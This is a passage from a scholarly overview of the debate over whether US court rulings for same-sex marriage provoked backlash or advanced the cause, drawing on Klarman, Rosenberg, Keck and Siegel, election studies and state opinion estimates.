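Klarman first developed the theory to explain the effects of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Klarman (2005), in *Brown and Lawrence (and Goodridge)*, argues that *Brown* desegregated very few Southern schools for nearly a decade but pushed the region's politics to extremes. Bull Connor, a Birmingham city commissioner who had left public life in 1953, won his seat back in 1957 by calling the incumbent weak on segregation. In 1963 he turned police dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, and television pictures of the violence helped pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964. On this account, *Brown* first set racial reform back in the South, then indirectly advanced it in a way the judges had not planned.

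In his account, *Goodridge* forced people to form an opinion because it was front-page news. Many states had already repealed sodomy laws or protected gay workers from discrimination without the public taking much notice. Because judges had made the decision, opponents could campaign against "activist judges" and warn that courts would spread same-sex marriage to other states. They could also use pictures of the weddings that followed in Massachusetts and San Francisco. In Ohio, Citizens for Community Values began meeting the day after Massachusetts couples started to marry. It collected more than 500,000 signatures for a constitutional ban and registered over 54,000 voters.

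Klarman thinks the order of reforms may matter most. In late 2003 most Americans accepted repealing sodomy laws and protecting gay workers, but they opposed same-sex marriage by about two to one. A poll for National Public Radio found 42 percent in favour of civil unions and 49 percent against. A Democrat could support the popular reforms and stay quiet about marriage until a court made it the main issue. In the National Public Radio poll, voters preferred President Bush to an unnamed Democrat by 46 percent to 42. After hearing where each candidate stood on marriage and civil unions, they preferred Bush by 51 percent to 35.

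Opponents also cared more than supporters did. The Pew Research Center found in February 2004 that 34 percent of opponents of same-sex marriage would refuse to vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on the issue, compared with 6 percent of supporters. Moderate politicians therefore had much more to lose by offending opponents. The last step in the argument is that states wrote their statutory bans into their constitutions.

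### Rosenberg's weak courts and D'Emilio's complaint

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Rosenberg argued that judges are usually unwilling to impose an unpopular right on the country and never able to. He thought *Brown* had mostly made little difference, and objected that an early version of Klarman's argument overstated the harm *Brown* did. A 2008 edition added eighty pages on same-sex marriage and gave countermobilization a much larger role in his argument.

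Rosenberg (2006), in *Courting Disaster*, counts courts among "all the wrong places" to look for change. He attributes growing acceptance of gay people to television, corporate policies and other cultural changes, and thinks activists should have focused on organising and registering voters. In *Saul Alinsky and the Litigation Campaign*, he writes that Alinsky, a community organiser, "would be disgusted" by the lawsuits.

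Rosenberg's and Klarman's theories differ on what a ruling does for the people who win it. If courts are as weak as Rosenberg thinks, couples should gain little. That fits Hawaii, where nobody married under the ruling, but not Massachusetts, where 10,168 same-sex couples had married by the end of 2007, according to figures Keck collected. Klarman can accept that the ruling worked in Massachusetts and still argue that it did harm in other states, which makes his theory harder to refute.

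Rosenberg's charge that the movement's lawyers put blind faith in courts is also weak. Michael Dorf, a law professor who had advised some of them, recalls in *Can the SCOTUS Bring About Social Change w/r/t SSM?* (Dorf on Law, 2015) that they were extremely cautious and worried constantly about losing, or about winning and provoking a backlash. Keck notes that while the Hawaii case was pending, the national groups discouraged suits in Alaska, Arizona, Florida and New York. They waited four years after the Hawaii ruling before suing in Vermont, where they had been organising politically. Their caution does not answer Klarman's argument about backlash, however, since a ruling could provoke opponents no matter who had brought the case.

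The historian John D'Emilio, the harshest critic inside the movement, called the marriage campaign "an unmitigated disaster" in 2006 and said it had "created a vast body of new antigay law" (quoted in Keck). He expected the marriage bans to slow progress long after the panic behind them had passed. Bronski reports that D'Emilio and Urvashi Vaid, another veteran leader, criticised the marriage strategy at a national conference of activists, with some approval from the audience.

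The Nation's *Beyond Gay Marriage* objected that the broader bans rolled back recognition that couples had spent decades winning. Even Matthew Coles, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union's gay rights project, said after the 2004 votes that "we are unprepared for the consequences of winning".

### Counting the bans

The spread of the bans is the best evidence for the theory. In 1996 Republicans introduced bills in 34 state legislatures to refuse recognition to same-sex marriages from elsewhere, and by 2001, 35 states had such laws. David Cole, a law professor, gives these figures in a 2013 review of Klarman's book *From the Closet to the Altar* in The New York Review of Books. No state yet allowed same-sex marriage, so only the prospect of a court ordering it can easily explain why legislators acted so quickly. Klarman also argues, plausibly, that few if any of the thirteen bans of 2004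 would have reached the ballot without the court rulings of the year before.

Keck replies that a statutory ban took nothing from couples who could not marry anyway. Constitutional bans did make change harder, but he judges that they closed off a realistic chance of near-term legal recognition in only two states, California and Wisconsin. He concedes that some couples lost more, because in at least eight states broad bans threatened benefits that local governments or public agencies already gave to employees' same-sex partners.

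He also argues that a list of setbacks means little without a list of gains. The table uses his counts, except that it lists 29 constitutional bans instead of 27, to include all three adopted in November 2008. It leaves out Hawaii's amendment, which was not itself a ban.

| States with | May 1993 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory ban on same-sex marriage | 3 | 45 |
| A constitutional ban | 0 | 29 |
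| A law against gay sex | 23 | 0 |
| A hate crimes law covering sexual orientation | 11 | 32 |
| A law against discrimination by sexual orientation | 8 | 20 |
| Some legal rights for same-sex couples | 0 | 11 |
| All or nearly all the state-law rights of marriage | 0 | 7 |
| Marriage licences for same-sex couples | 0 | 2 |

These figures count against the idea that the marriage cases stopped progress on everything else, but they do not show that the cases caused the gains. Several gains had other sources. The US Supreme Court struck down the last laws against gay sex in 2003, and many hate crimes laws followed the murder of a gay student, Matthew Shepard, in 1998. In Klarman's favour, six states added or widened protections against discrimination in the two years before the Hawaii ruling, and only four did so in the six years after it. The pace recovered later, with five states acting in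 2007 alone.

### Lost seats in Vermont and Iowa

Vermont is the clearest case of politicians losing support because of a court's decision. Most Vermonters opposed the civil unions bill that the legislature passed in 2000 to comply with *Baker v. State*. After Governor Howard Dean signed it, his lead over his challenger fell by twenty points. That autumn, sixteen legislators who had supported the bill lost their seats, and Republicans took the state House from the Democrats. Legislators in other states had good reason to be wary of supporting similar bills.

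The civil unions law survived, however, and Democrats kept the state Senate. Dean beat his Republican opponent by about twelve points, although he only just cleared the 50 percent he needed to keep the legislature from choosing the governor. The lieutenant governor, who supported same-sex marriage outright, also won re-election. US Senator Jim Jeffords, a Republican who had backed civil unions, was re-elected by a landslide.

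Massachusetts, the next state whose high court ruled for same-sex couples, had the opposite result from Vermont. Keck reports that in 2004 all seven legislators who faced primary challenges over their support for same-sex marriage won, while two incumbents who opposed it lost. In 2007 opponents of *Goodridge* needed the votes of a quarter of the legislature to advance their proposed amendment and did not get them.

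In November 2010, Iowa voters removed three of the seven justices who had joined *Varnum v. Brien*: Chief Justice Marsha Ternus, David Baker and Michael Streit. Iowa's justices face periodic retention votes, in which the public decides whether to keep them, and these three were the only ones on the ballot that year. Social conservatives campaigned against them over the ruling with money from national groups, and only about 45 percent of voters chose to keep each one. No Iowa justice had lost a retention vote since the system began in 1962.

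The 2010 vote that removed three Iowa justices is a strong example of countermobilization, and it could have frightened judges in other states. But it did not change Iowa's marriage law, and a fourth member of the *Varnum* court, David Wiggins, survived a similar campaign in 2012. Klarman had predicted in 2005 that few state judges would risk following Massachusetts, but the high courts of California, Connecticut and Iowa did so within four years.

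### Whether *Goodridge* re-elected President Bush

If *Goodridge* gave Bush a second term, it did its supporters far more harm than the loss of a few seats in Vermont. In 2004 Bush won Ohio, where a ban on same-sex marriage was on the same ballot, by about two points, and he would have lost the presidency without the state. Klarman points out that Bush's share of the vote among older, less educated, religious and Black voters rose more in Ohio than it did nationally, and that these groups were more likely than others to oppose same-sex marriage. Catholics also moved towards him. America (2005), a Catholic magazine, reports an estimate by the political scientist John Green that their shift in Ohio gained Bush 172,000 votes, more than his margin there. The estimate does not establish why they moved, though the magazine saw evidence that the marriage issue had influenced many of them.

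Commentators at the time relied mostly on one question in the national exit poll, which asked voters to choose the most important issue. "Moral values" was the most common answer, at 22 percent, and 80 percent of the voters who chose it had voted for Bush. *Moral Issues and Voter Decision Making in the 2004 Presidential Election* (Hillygus and Shields, 2005) explains why this is poor evidence. "Moral values" could refer to marriage, abortion or a candidate's character, while the other choices were specific. It also barely led the economy, at 20 percent, and terrorism, at 19 percent.

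Paul Freedman reported in Slate's *The Gay Marriage Myth* (2004) that voters in states with marriage measures did mention moral issues more often than voters elsewhere, by 25.0 percent to 20.9 percent. But voters in those states may already have been more concerned with morality. Freedman also found that the link between moral concerns and voting for Bush was no stronger in 2004 than in 2000, so it could not explain why Bush did better the second time.

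Hillygus and Shields used a better source, a national post-election survey of more than 2,800 people, to estimate how each issue affected a person's vote after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Moving from the view least favourable to Bush to the most favourable raised the chance of voting for him by 74 points on the Iraq war, 68.5 on the economy and 22 on same-sex marriage. Among independents, in battleground states and in states with a marriage measure, opinions on same-sex marriage had no significant effect. Party loyalty was also strong, with only 18 percent of Democrats who opposed same-sex marriage voting for Bush.

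This kind of survey is more useful for understanding how people voted than why they turned out, and Klarman's argument is partly about turnout. Klein, in *Anti-Gay Backlash*, disputes that the San Francisco weddings drew evangelicals to the polls who would otherwise have stayed home. Cole, citing her work, notes that weekly churchgoers were 42 percent of voters in both 2000 and 2004, and that Bush's share of them rose only from 63 to 64 percent. He adds that turnout was less than one percent higher in states with marriage measures, and that this difference arose mostly because three of them were battleground states. According to the Cato Institute, however, the political scientist Simon Jackman found that the measures tended to raise turnout, though not Bush's share of the vote. He found no clear relationship across Ohio's counties between higher turnout, support for the ban and gains for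 Bush.

Stephen Ansolabehere and Charles Stewart went further in the Boston Review in 2005, arguing from election returns that the measures had slightly helped John Kerry, the Democratic candidate. Bush's share of the two-party vote fell from 49.7 to 49.6 percent in the three battleground states with a measure (Michigan, Ohio and Oregon), but rose by a percentage point in six battleground states without one. In states with measures, Bush gained in counties that were already strongly Republican and did worse in closely divided ones, which suggests that the measures brought out voters on both sides.

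All these comparisons between states test whether the ballot measures helped Bush. They would miss any effect *Goodridge* had through the national news, because it would have influenced voters in every state. The survey is a better test of that, and it suggests that marriage mattered much less than the war or the economy. Still, Kerry would have won Ohio if fewer than 60,000 people, about one voter in a hundred, had switched from Bush to him. None of these studies is precise enough to rule out an effect that small. Marriage was probably a minor influence on the election, but nobody can show that Bush would have won without it.

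Klarman's claims about Senate races are stronger for Kentucky than for South Dakota. Jim Bunning narrowly won re-election in Kentucky after a clumsy campaign, and a popular ban on same-sex marriage on the same ballot may have saved him by raising conservative turnout. Klarman also mistakenly writes that a ban on South Dakota's ballot helped John Thune defeat Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate. South Dakota did not vote on a ban until 2006, though Thune did campaign on the issue.

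In his second term, Bush also appointed Roberts and Alito to the Supreme Court, and Klarman expected Bush's judges to delay legal recognition. Both justices dissented in *Obergefell*.

### When Klarman stopped expecting a backlash

Klarman later softened his position. His 2012 book describes a pattern of two steps forward and one step back, according to Legal History Blog's *Gay Marriage, the Courts, and the Lessons of History* (2013). Cole notes that Klarman concedes in the book that litigation may have helped same-sex marriage on balance, but maintains that it hurt other gay rights and liberal causes.

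The book also accepts that if legislatures in Hawaii or Massachusetts had acted when the courts did, they would probably have set off backlashes "similar in scope" (quoted in The American Prospect). Legislation had provoked a backlash before. In 1977, after a campaign led by the singer Anita Bryant, voters in Dade County, Florida, repealed an antidiscrimination ordinance that elected commissioners had passed. The concession removes much of the special blame from judges and turns the argument into one about any reform that gets well ahead of the public.

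In March 2013, with the Proposition 8 case before the US Supreme Court, Klarman forecast that a national ruling for same-sex marriage would meet little resistance. In the Los Angeles Times' *A gay marriage backlash?*, he names four conditions that make a backlash likely:

- The ruling goes against public opinion.
- Opponents care more about the issue than supporters do.
- Opposition is concentrated in certain regions, whose politicians gain by resisting.
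- Officials can easily get around the ruling.

By 2013 supporters outnumbered opponents nationally, and Klarman thought the gap in intensity between the two sides had closed. Opposition was still strong in the South, but clerks had no discretion to refuse couples who met the legal requirements. After *Brown*, by contrast, Southern officials could keep schools segregated through pupil assignments. Klarman also stressed that a ruling would have little effect on opponents' daily lives. White segregationists had to send their children to integrated schools, but opponents of same-sex marriage would mostly see a gay couple who already lived down the street get a marriage licence.

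He repeated the forecast after *Obergefell* in History News Network's *Why Liberals Shouldn’t Worry About a Backlash to the Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, adding that a few clerks might resign or refuse. He was mostly right. Officials complied nearly everywhere, but Kim Davis refused to issue licences, and Roy Moore, the chief justice of Alabama, told local judges in January 2016 not to issue them to same-sex couples. A state judicial court suspended Moore for doing so.

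The largely accurate forecast supports the theory, but it is less clear which of the theory's conditions explain the outcome. Klarman acknowledges that Americans were about evenly divided over *Brown* and over *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, and that both met massive resistance, so such resistance does not require a national majority against the ruling. In Mississippi in 2015, more than 65 percent of people opposed same-sex marriage, but couples married anyway, which suggests that a hostile local majority is not enough to produce such resistance.

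The effect on daily life and the difficulty of evasion also cannot explain the change since 2003, because *Goodridge* affected its opponents' lives just as little and Massachusetts officials could not easily evade it. By 2015, public opinion had changed, and so had the legal means of fighting back. State amendments had kept other states' courts from following *Goodridge*, but they could not override *Obergefell*. Opponents therefore had nothing useful to put on a ballot, which may explain part of the calm that Klarman predicted.

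## The case that court victories made later majorities possible

Thomas Keck accepts most of the setbacks that Klarman and Rosenberg describe but denies that they were the rulings' main effect. He argues that even an unpopular ruling can change what legislators, couples and voters do. He builds on William Eskridge's history of Vermont's civil unions, Ellen Andersen's study of the lawyers at Lambda Legal, and Daniel Pinello's interviews with couples who married or tried to. None of them thinks courts can produce social change alone, and Andersen agrees with Rosenberg that judges cannot do so when they stray too far from the values of the other branches of government.

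### How an unpopular ruling could help

Officials usually obeyed the courts. Legislators in Vermont and New Jersey created civil unions when judges required equal benefits, and clerks in Massachusetts issued marriage licences. Obedience had also mattered in older disputes over laws against gay sex. State legislatures had largely stopped repealing those laws by 1983, and lawsuits then ended them in at least twenty states. By the end of 2007, about 80,000 couples had married or entered a civil union or similar status, but more than half of them had registered in California, where legislators had created domestic partnerships without a court order.

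Lawsuits also forced legislators to consider an issue they had avoided. Before the Hawaii ruling of 1993, no state legislature had passed even a limited domestic partnership bill. Between 1997 and 2008, legislators in twelve states voted to expand the rights of same-sex couples. David Cole attributes the difference, in The New York Review of Books, to the fact that a legislature can ignore an unpopular request but a court has to answer a lawsuit. If Ninia Baehr had asked Hawaii's legislators for a marriage law, he writes, they would have dismissed her as "a nut". But the attention that lawsuits brought also led to the Defense of Marriage Act.

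Once couples were suing for marriage, civil unions began to look moderate. In 1989, 23 percent of Americans told Gallup that gay couples should have the same legal rights as married couples. After *Goodridge*, as many as 56 percent favoured civil unions with some of those rights, though the questions differ, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Politicians moved in the same direction. President Bush endorsed civil unions during the 2004 campaign while calling for a federal amendment against same-sex marriage. In *From the Courthouse to the Chalkboard*, Burke (2013) doubts that Bush and others would have accepted civil unions so quickly without *Goodridge*. Burke also notes that Klarman himself credits the marriage campaign with making civil unions the compromise.

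A lawsuit could give sympathetic legislators political cover. Connecticut's legislature created civil unions in 2005 while a marriage case was pending there, and legislators in California, New Jersey and New York also expanded couples' rights during lawsuits. In Oregon and Washington, legislators acted only after courts had rejected the couples' claims. Keck counts both patterns as effects of litigation. He also credits litigation with the new laws in Maine and New Hampshire, where nobody had sued, because couples could see what neighbouring states had done. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test because it fits every sequence of events.

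Rulings also raised couples' expectations. The Hawaii case encouraged organising and then a lawsuit in Vermont. Mary Bonauto, one of the lawyers in that lawsuit, later led the *Goodridge* case. Many of the fifty couples Pinello interviewed after *Goodridge* had never expected to be able to marry in their lifetimes. In early 2004, about 3,000 couples married in Portland, Oregon, after the weddings in San Francisco. This enthusiasm could also help opponents. Burke reports that Klarman's 2012 book blames the San Francisco weddings more than *Goodridge* for the backlash in 2004.

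Finally, a court ruling changes which side has to win the next vote. Opponents of a bill in an American state have many chances to stop it, in committees, in a second chamber or through a governor's veto. Once a court has allowed same-sex marriage, the obstacles that protected the old marriage law protect the new one, and married couples have a personal reason to defend it.

### Massachusetts from 2004 to 2007

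In March 2004, before any couple had married under *Goodridge*, Massachusetts legislators voted 105 to 92 for a constitutional amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage and created civil unions. The next legislature also had to approve it, and the public could not vote on it before November 2006. Governor Romney wanted the court to delay its ruling until then. The Los Angeles Times' *Massachusetts Legislature Moves to Bar Gay Marriages* reports that the state's attorney general refused to ask for a delay on his behalf. Couples therefore began marrying in May.

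More than 6,000 couples married in the first eight months. By spring 2005, the vast majority of residents told pollsters that same-sex marriage had not harmed the state's quality of life. Supporters also gained seats in the legislature, including three open seats in 2004 and three in special elections in early 2005. That September, the new legislature rejected the amendment on its required second vote, as JURIST's *BREAKING NEWS ~ Massachusetts legislature rejects gay marriage ban* (2005) reported.

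Opponents then started again with a petition for an amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage without providing for civil unions, but left existing marriages valid. They collected more than 170,000 signatures in sixty days, a state record according to The Boston Pilot's *Marriage amendment defeated*. An amendment proposed by petition needed the votes of only a quarter of the legislators, 50 out of 200, but in two successive legislatures.

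Supporters of same-sex marriage had a majority, but that was not enough to defeat the petition, so they tried to avoid a vote. In November 2006 legislators voted 109 to 87 to recess until 2 January, the last day of the session. The amendment came up that day anyway and received 62 votes, twelve more than it needed, according to JURIST's *Massachusetts lawmakers push same-sex marriage ban forward* (2007).

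On 14 June 2007 the next legislature voted 151 to 45 against the amendment, leaving it five votes short. *Massachusetts Gay Marriage to Remain Legal* (Belluck, 2007) attributes the result to newly elected legislators, lobbying by gay rights groups and the election of Governor Deval Patrick, who supported same-sex marriage and offered to raise money in legislators' districts. By then about 8,500 same-sex couples had married, and some had met their representatives. Paul Kujawski, a Democrat from a conservative Catholic neighbourhood, switched his vote after these meetings, saying he "couldn't take away the happiness those people have been able to enjoy." Senator Gale Candaras also switched. One older constituent had wanted a public vote but changed her mind after a gay couple moved in nearby and helped with her lawn.

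These accounts support Keck's argument that marriages create their own defenders, but the governor's fund-raising offer was ordinary politics. The Week's *Gay marriage reaffirmed* reports opponents' complaint that citizens should decide the issue instead of "judicial fiat". Massachusetts voters never decided it directly. The amendment might well have lost, since 56 percent said in an April 2007 poll that they would oppose it, but the Proposition 8 campaign showed that a lead in the polls can disappear.

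### Amending the constitution in Massachusetts and California

California's constitution was much easier to amend. An amendment needed a petition with signatures equal to eight percent of the votes in the last election for governor, then a simple majority in one statewide vote. It did not need the legislature's approval. The last column below shows how soon a popular vote could be held after couples began marrying.

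| Route | Requirements before the popular vote | Earliest vote |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, amendment proposed by legislators | A majority of legislators in two successive legislatures | Two and a half years (November 2006) |
| Massachusetts, amendment proposed by petition in 2005 | Signatures, then a quarter of legislators in two successive legislatures | Four and a half years (November 2008) |
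| California, amendment proposed by petition | Signatures | Under five months (November 2008) |

About 18,000 couples married in California before Proposition 8 passed. That was roughly three times as many as in the first eight months in Massachusetts, although California had almost six times the population. Their marriages did not save the ruling; the couples had less than five months to win over neighbours before the vote, and no group of legislators could block the measure.

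Under California's rules, opponents of *Goodridge* could probably have forced a vote in November 2004, soon after a majority of Massachusetts legislators voted for a ban. The ruling therefore survived partly because of an amendment procedure unrelated to marriage. Opponents in Connecticut had even fewer options. Less than a month after the state's high court ruled for same-sex couples in October 2008, they urged voters to call a convention that could propose amendments, but 59 percent voted no.

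*Lawyering for Marriage Equality* (Cummings and NeJaime, 2010), a close study of California, questions whether rulings for same-sex couples harmed the cause there, although Klarman could fairly cite the state as a case in which a court moved too soon. Opponents were already collecting signatures for Proposition 8 before the court ruled, which gives the paper's view some support.

### Siegel on conflict as public argument

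Chief Justice Roberts warned that judges were closing a debate. Siegel (2017), a Yale law professor, replies in *Community in Conflict* that court rulings gave people on both sides new reasons to argue and new places to do it. Each side had to persuade judges, officials and voters who did not already agree with it. She argues that each side borrowed from the other to do this, with gay rights advocates beginning to speak of commitment and family and their opponents beginning to speak of equality.

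Siegel's main evidence is that opponents changed what they said in public. During the 1996 debate on the Defense of Marriage Act, one congressman said homosexuality was based on "perversion" and "lust". Siegel credits two US Supreme Court rulings with making such language harder to use. *Romer v. Evans*, decided two months before those remarks, held that hostility to gay people could not justify a law, and a 2003 ruling held that states could not punish gay sex. In the 2000s, lawyers defending marriage restrictions argued more often that heterosexual couples needed an incentive to marry because they could conceive by accident, or that voters should decide. In the Proposition 8 case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked the sponsors' lawyer, Charles Cooper, for any rational basis outside marriage for a state to disadvantage gay people, and he could not think of one.

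Siegel thinks the argument also kept the losing side attached to the constitutional system. After Kim Davis refused to issue marriage licences, the conservative columnist Michael Gerson wrote that she should do her job or resign. He told people who disliked *Obergefell* to elect a president who would appoint different justices, or to amend the Constitution. Many opponents turned to elections and to claims for religious exemptions. In Siegel's view, a ruling doesn't need the support of a national majority, and it doesn't end the dispute even when it has that support.

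Public arguments did change, but courts may have been only part of the cause. In September 1996, Hawaii's lawyers were already defending the state's law mostly with evidence about children, while some members of Congress were still condemning homosexuality outright. Lawyers adapt to what judges will accept, and polite arguments in court do not prove that opponents had come to respect gay couples. Siegel says she does not try to measure how much of the change in social norms came from courts.

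She also treats the bans as a sign that the couples' claim was gaining authority, because opponents would have had less reason to organise against a hopeless cause. This is plausible for the laws that followed the Hawaii ruling. But if victories and defeats both count as evidence of progress, some other kind of evidence has to be able to count against her argument.

### Whether there was a better alternative

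Rosenberg wrote that same-sex marriage would have been better served if its supporters "had never brought litigation, or had lost their cases." Keck answers that the national organisations could not have prevented the lawsuits and could only choose whether to help. Couples in Hawaii and elsewhere wanted health insurance and parental rights, and they would have sued with private lawyers anyway.

He also doubts that they would have done better in legislatures. The District of Columbia's council approved a domestic partnership registry in 1992, and Congress blocked it for ten years. California's legislature passed a limited partnership bill in 1994, and the governor vetoed it. When elected officials did act, opponents often fought them. In at least 28 local jurisdictions since 1993, actual or proposed partnership rights led to a repeal campaign or a lawsuit, and opponents won in nine. Given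 these cases, opponents would probably have mobilized even if advocates had avoided the courts, although a fight over one city's benefits was much smaller than the national reaction to *Goodridge*.

Klarman's claim that rulings upset the natural order of reform is also open to question. Eskridge found that states usually began by repealing laws against gay sex, then covered hate crimes and job discrimination, and recognised couples last. Keck finds that this sequence continued during the lawsuits. In 2007 alone, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Oregon extended all spousal rights under state law to same-sex couples. In *Backlash to the Future?*, Greenhouse and Siegel (2013) conclude that activists should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each possible lawsuit instead of assuming that it will backfire.

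### Mechanisms without measurements

Keck can give an example of every mechanism but cannot say how much each one mattered. He also published in 2009, when he knew which rulings had survived. Lawyers had chosen to sue in states with sympathetic courts and political cultures, so later progress there could reflect those conditions as much as the lawsuits.

The choice of case can also favour either side. Klarman started from *Brown*, which met fierce resistance. Schacter (2009), in *Courts and The Politics of Backlash*, looks instead at the 1948 California ruling that struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage. That ruling drew hardly any political reaction, even though broad public acceptance of interracial marriage was still decades away and Californians could already amend their constitution by petition. The 1948 case is good evidence that an unpopular ruling does not always provoke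 a reaction, but it does not show whether such a ruling helps change people's minds.

Attitudes were also changing for reasons unrelated to marriage cases. Burke notes that in 1992, a year before the Hawaii ruling, 43 percent of Americans said they knew a gay person, about twice the share of seven years earlier. He thinks that people coming out transformed how younger generations saw homosexuality, and that court rulings hardly affected this trend either way. To illustrate, he describes a judge who took his class on *Brown* and filled a chalkboard with events in American race relations, only a few of which were court cases.

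In *Varieties of Constitutional Experience*, Nan Hunter (2017), another legal scholar, credits the national victory above all to a campaign designed to win over undecided voters in ballot measure elections. Lawyers then used the messages that had worked best with those voters, and judges adopted similar reasoning. If she is right, influence ran from campaigns to courts in the later years. Keck could still reply that without the early rulings there might have been no marriage campaign.

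### How to tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts can explain why a ruling was followed by bans in some states and new rights in others, so comparing similar states whose courts ruled differently is a better test than adding up gains and losses. If Keck is right, couples should have gained the right to marry sooner where they won in court, whereas Rosenberg's account implies that they should have done at least as well where they lost.

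The high courts of Massachusetts, California and Connecticut each ruled for same-sex couples by one vote. The high courts of Washington and Maryland ruled against them by one vote, and New York's also ruled against them. Same-sex couples could marry in Massachusetts from 2004 and in Connecticut from 2008. New York's legislature legalized same-sex marriage in 2011, and voters in Washington and Maryland approved it in 2012. Winning in court seems to have brought marriage forward by several years in Massachusetts and Connecticut. California was an exception. Its couples lost the right to marry after five months and did not regain it until 2013, after same-sex marriage had become legal in all three states whose courts had ruled against it.

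Six states are too few for a firm conclusion, and they influenced one another. By 2011, New York's legislators could look at seven years of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, where a court had legalized it. Comparing states can therefore suggest what a ruling did in the state where it was made, but not whether the country would have changed sooner or later if every court had refused. To study that question, Burke recommends comparing countries where courts played a large part with countries where they did not.

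## How far rulings and laws departed from majority opinion

Klarman and Keck argue about what happens when a court gets ahead of the public. How far ahead the courts actually were is a separate question, and some scholars think the answer is usually not far. Klarman is one of them, alongside his argument about backlash. "Courts are almost never at the vanguard of social change," writes Klarman, in *Is Public Opinion on Gay Marriage Ahead of the Supreme Court's?*

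### The claim that courts follow majorities

Klarman (2013) argues in *Windsor and Brown* that neither *Windsor* nor *Brown v. Board of Education* would have been conceivable twenty years earlier. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who joined *Brown*, later said that before 1950 he would have upheld school segregation because public opinion "had not then crystallized against it."

In explaining *Windsor*, Klarman, like Burke, stresses the effect of gay people coming out. By 2000 three-quarters of Americans said that a gay friend, relative or coworker had come out to them. In a 2003 survey, 63 percent of people without close gay friends or relatives thought same-sex marriage would undermine the country's morals, compared with 13 percent of those who had them. Part of that gap probably arises because gay people come out more readily to those they expect to be sympathetic. Klarman thinks public opinion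 made the ruling possible but not certain, and that the result depended on who happened to be on the Court.

Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, argues in *The Will of the People* (2011), a summary of his book of that name, that on major issues the justices "tend to come into line with popular opinion" over time. The process can be slow. In a passage quoted in *The Influenced Court*, a review of the book, he describes the Court ruling, the public responding, and the Court eventually accepting the public's settled view. This argument is hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the Court has not yet had time to come into line after an unpopular ruling.

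The argument also resolves only part of Bickel's difficulty. Primus, in *Public Consensus as Constitutional Authority*, accepts that it addresses the fear that judges will run the country against the majority's wishes. But the argument does not explain what gives judges authority when they do go against the majority.

According to Legal History Blog, Klarman has several explanations for why rulings provoke so much resistance if courts stay so close to public opinion. Judges are more insulated from voters than legislators are, so they can misread the public. They also tend to share the views of educated and wealthy people, who support gay rights more than others do. A committed minority can also organise against a ruling that most people like. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory that courts stay close to public opinion hard to disprove.

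### Estimating opinion in one state

Testing the theory requires knowing what people thought in each court's jurisdiction. A national poll of a thousand adults may include fewer than ten from a small state. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) compensates for such small samples by using the whole national sample to estimate how opinion varies among different kinds of people.

Suppose a poll reached eight people in a small state and five favoured same-sex marriage. That is 62.5 percent, but one different answer would have moved the figure by 12.5 points. The national sample is large enough to show that 55 percent of adults under 45 and 35 percent of older adults are in favour. The eight residents were more favourable than people of the same ages elsewhere, so the regression step raises both figures for the state, but only slightly, to 59 and 39 percent, because there are so few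 respondents. Poststratification then weights the age groups by their size. If 30 percent of the state's adults are under 45 according to the census, the estimate is 0.3 × 59 + 0.7 × 39, or 45 percent.

Kastellec (2018), in *Judicial Federalism and Representation*, estimated support for same-sex marriage in each state by combining 69 polls from 1993 to 2015, with 76,064 responses. He sorted people by sex, race, age and education into 96 types in each state, and took account of how each state voted and how many evangelicals and Mormons lived there. He then compared his estimates with the votes on constitutional bans. For the nine measures that dealt only with same-sex marriage, the estimates differed from the vote by an average of 2.8 points and never by more than five.

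### Seven rulings and the public

The table uses Kastellec's estimates for the state rulings and national polls for the two federal ones. The ranges show statistical uncertainty.

| Ruling | Percent in favour of same-sex marriage | Source and question | Distance from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1993 | 32 (21–44) | Kastellec: polls on legalising same-sex marriage | 18 points below |
| Vermont, 1999 | Under 50 | Same | Below |
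| Massachusetts, 2003 | Just over 50 | Same | Slightly above |
| California, 2008 | 52 | Same | 2 points above |
| Iowa, 2009 | 42 (38–45) | Same | 8 points below |
| Iowa, 2009 (second measure) | 28 (24–32) | University of Iowa poll, October 2008, with civil unions as another option | 22 points below |
| *Windsor*, 2013 | 53 | CBS News national poll, March 2013: should same-sex marriage be legal? | 3 points above |
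| *Obergefell*, 2015 | 60 | Gallup national poll, May 2015: should the law treat same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights? | 10 points above |

Three of the seven, in Hawaii, Vermont and Iowa, were court rulings that went against majority opinion. The estimate of support for same-sex marriage in Hawaii is the least certain, because national polls usually leave the state out and the estimate depends heavily on the model. But even the top of its range is below half, and 71 percent of Hawaii's voters backed the 1998 amendment. Vermont's court did not require the state to allow same-sex marriage, so a poll question about marriage overstates how far the ruling departed from public opinion.

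Opinion in Massachusetts and California was too evenly divided to say which side had the majority. Massachusetts was the first state where estimated support passed 50 percent, in 2002. In California in 2008, 52 percent of adults were in favour by Kastellec's estimate, yet 52 percent of voters approved Proposition 8 that November. Voters are not a representative sample of adults, and an error of a few points in the estimates would be enough to reverse the majority. *Windsor* also matched public opinion less closely than it appears to, because it concerned federal recognition of marriages that states already allowed.

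Iowa is the clearest case of a ruling that went against majority opinion. Only one Iowan in four thought same-sex marriage should be legal, according to *The legalization of same-sex marriage in a state is a signal* (Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert, 2014). A *Des Moines Register* poll taken five months after the ruling found that 26 percent favoured it, 43 percent opposed it, and 31 percent did not much care or were unsure (Box Turtle Bulletin, 2009).

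These figures are much lower than Kastellec's 42 percent, mostly because of the answers people could choose from. The University of Iowa poll, which appears to be the one the judges cited in *Varnum*, offered civil unions as an option, and some people who choose civil unions would support marriage if the only alternative were no legal recognition. Kastellec also left out people who gave no answer, which raises the percentage in favour. Newswise's *Political scientists examine support for gay marriage in Iowa* (2008) gives the Iowa poll's margin of error as four points. Results can also vary when the question stays the same. Windy City Times' *Surveys show various views on gay marriage* (2009) reports that support in a national CBS and *New York Times* poll with three options rose from 33 to 42 percent in a month. Still, no measure for Iowa comes close to a majority.

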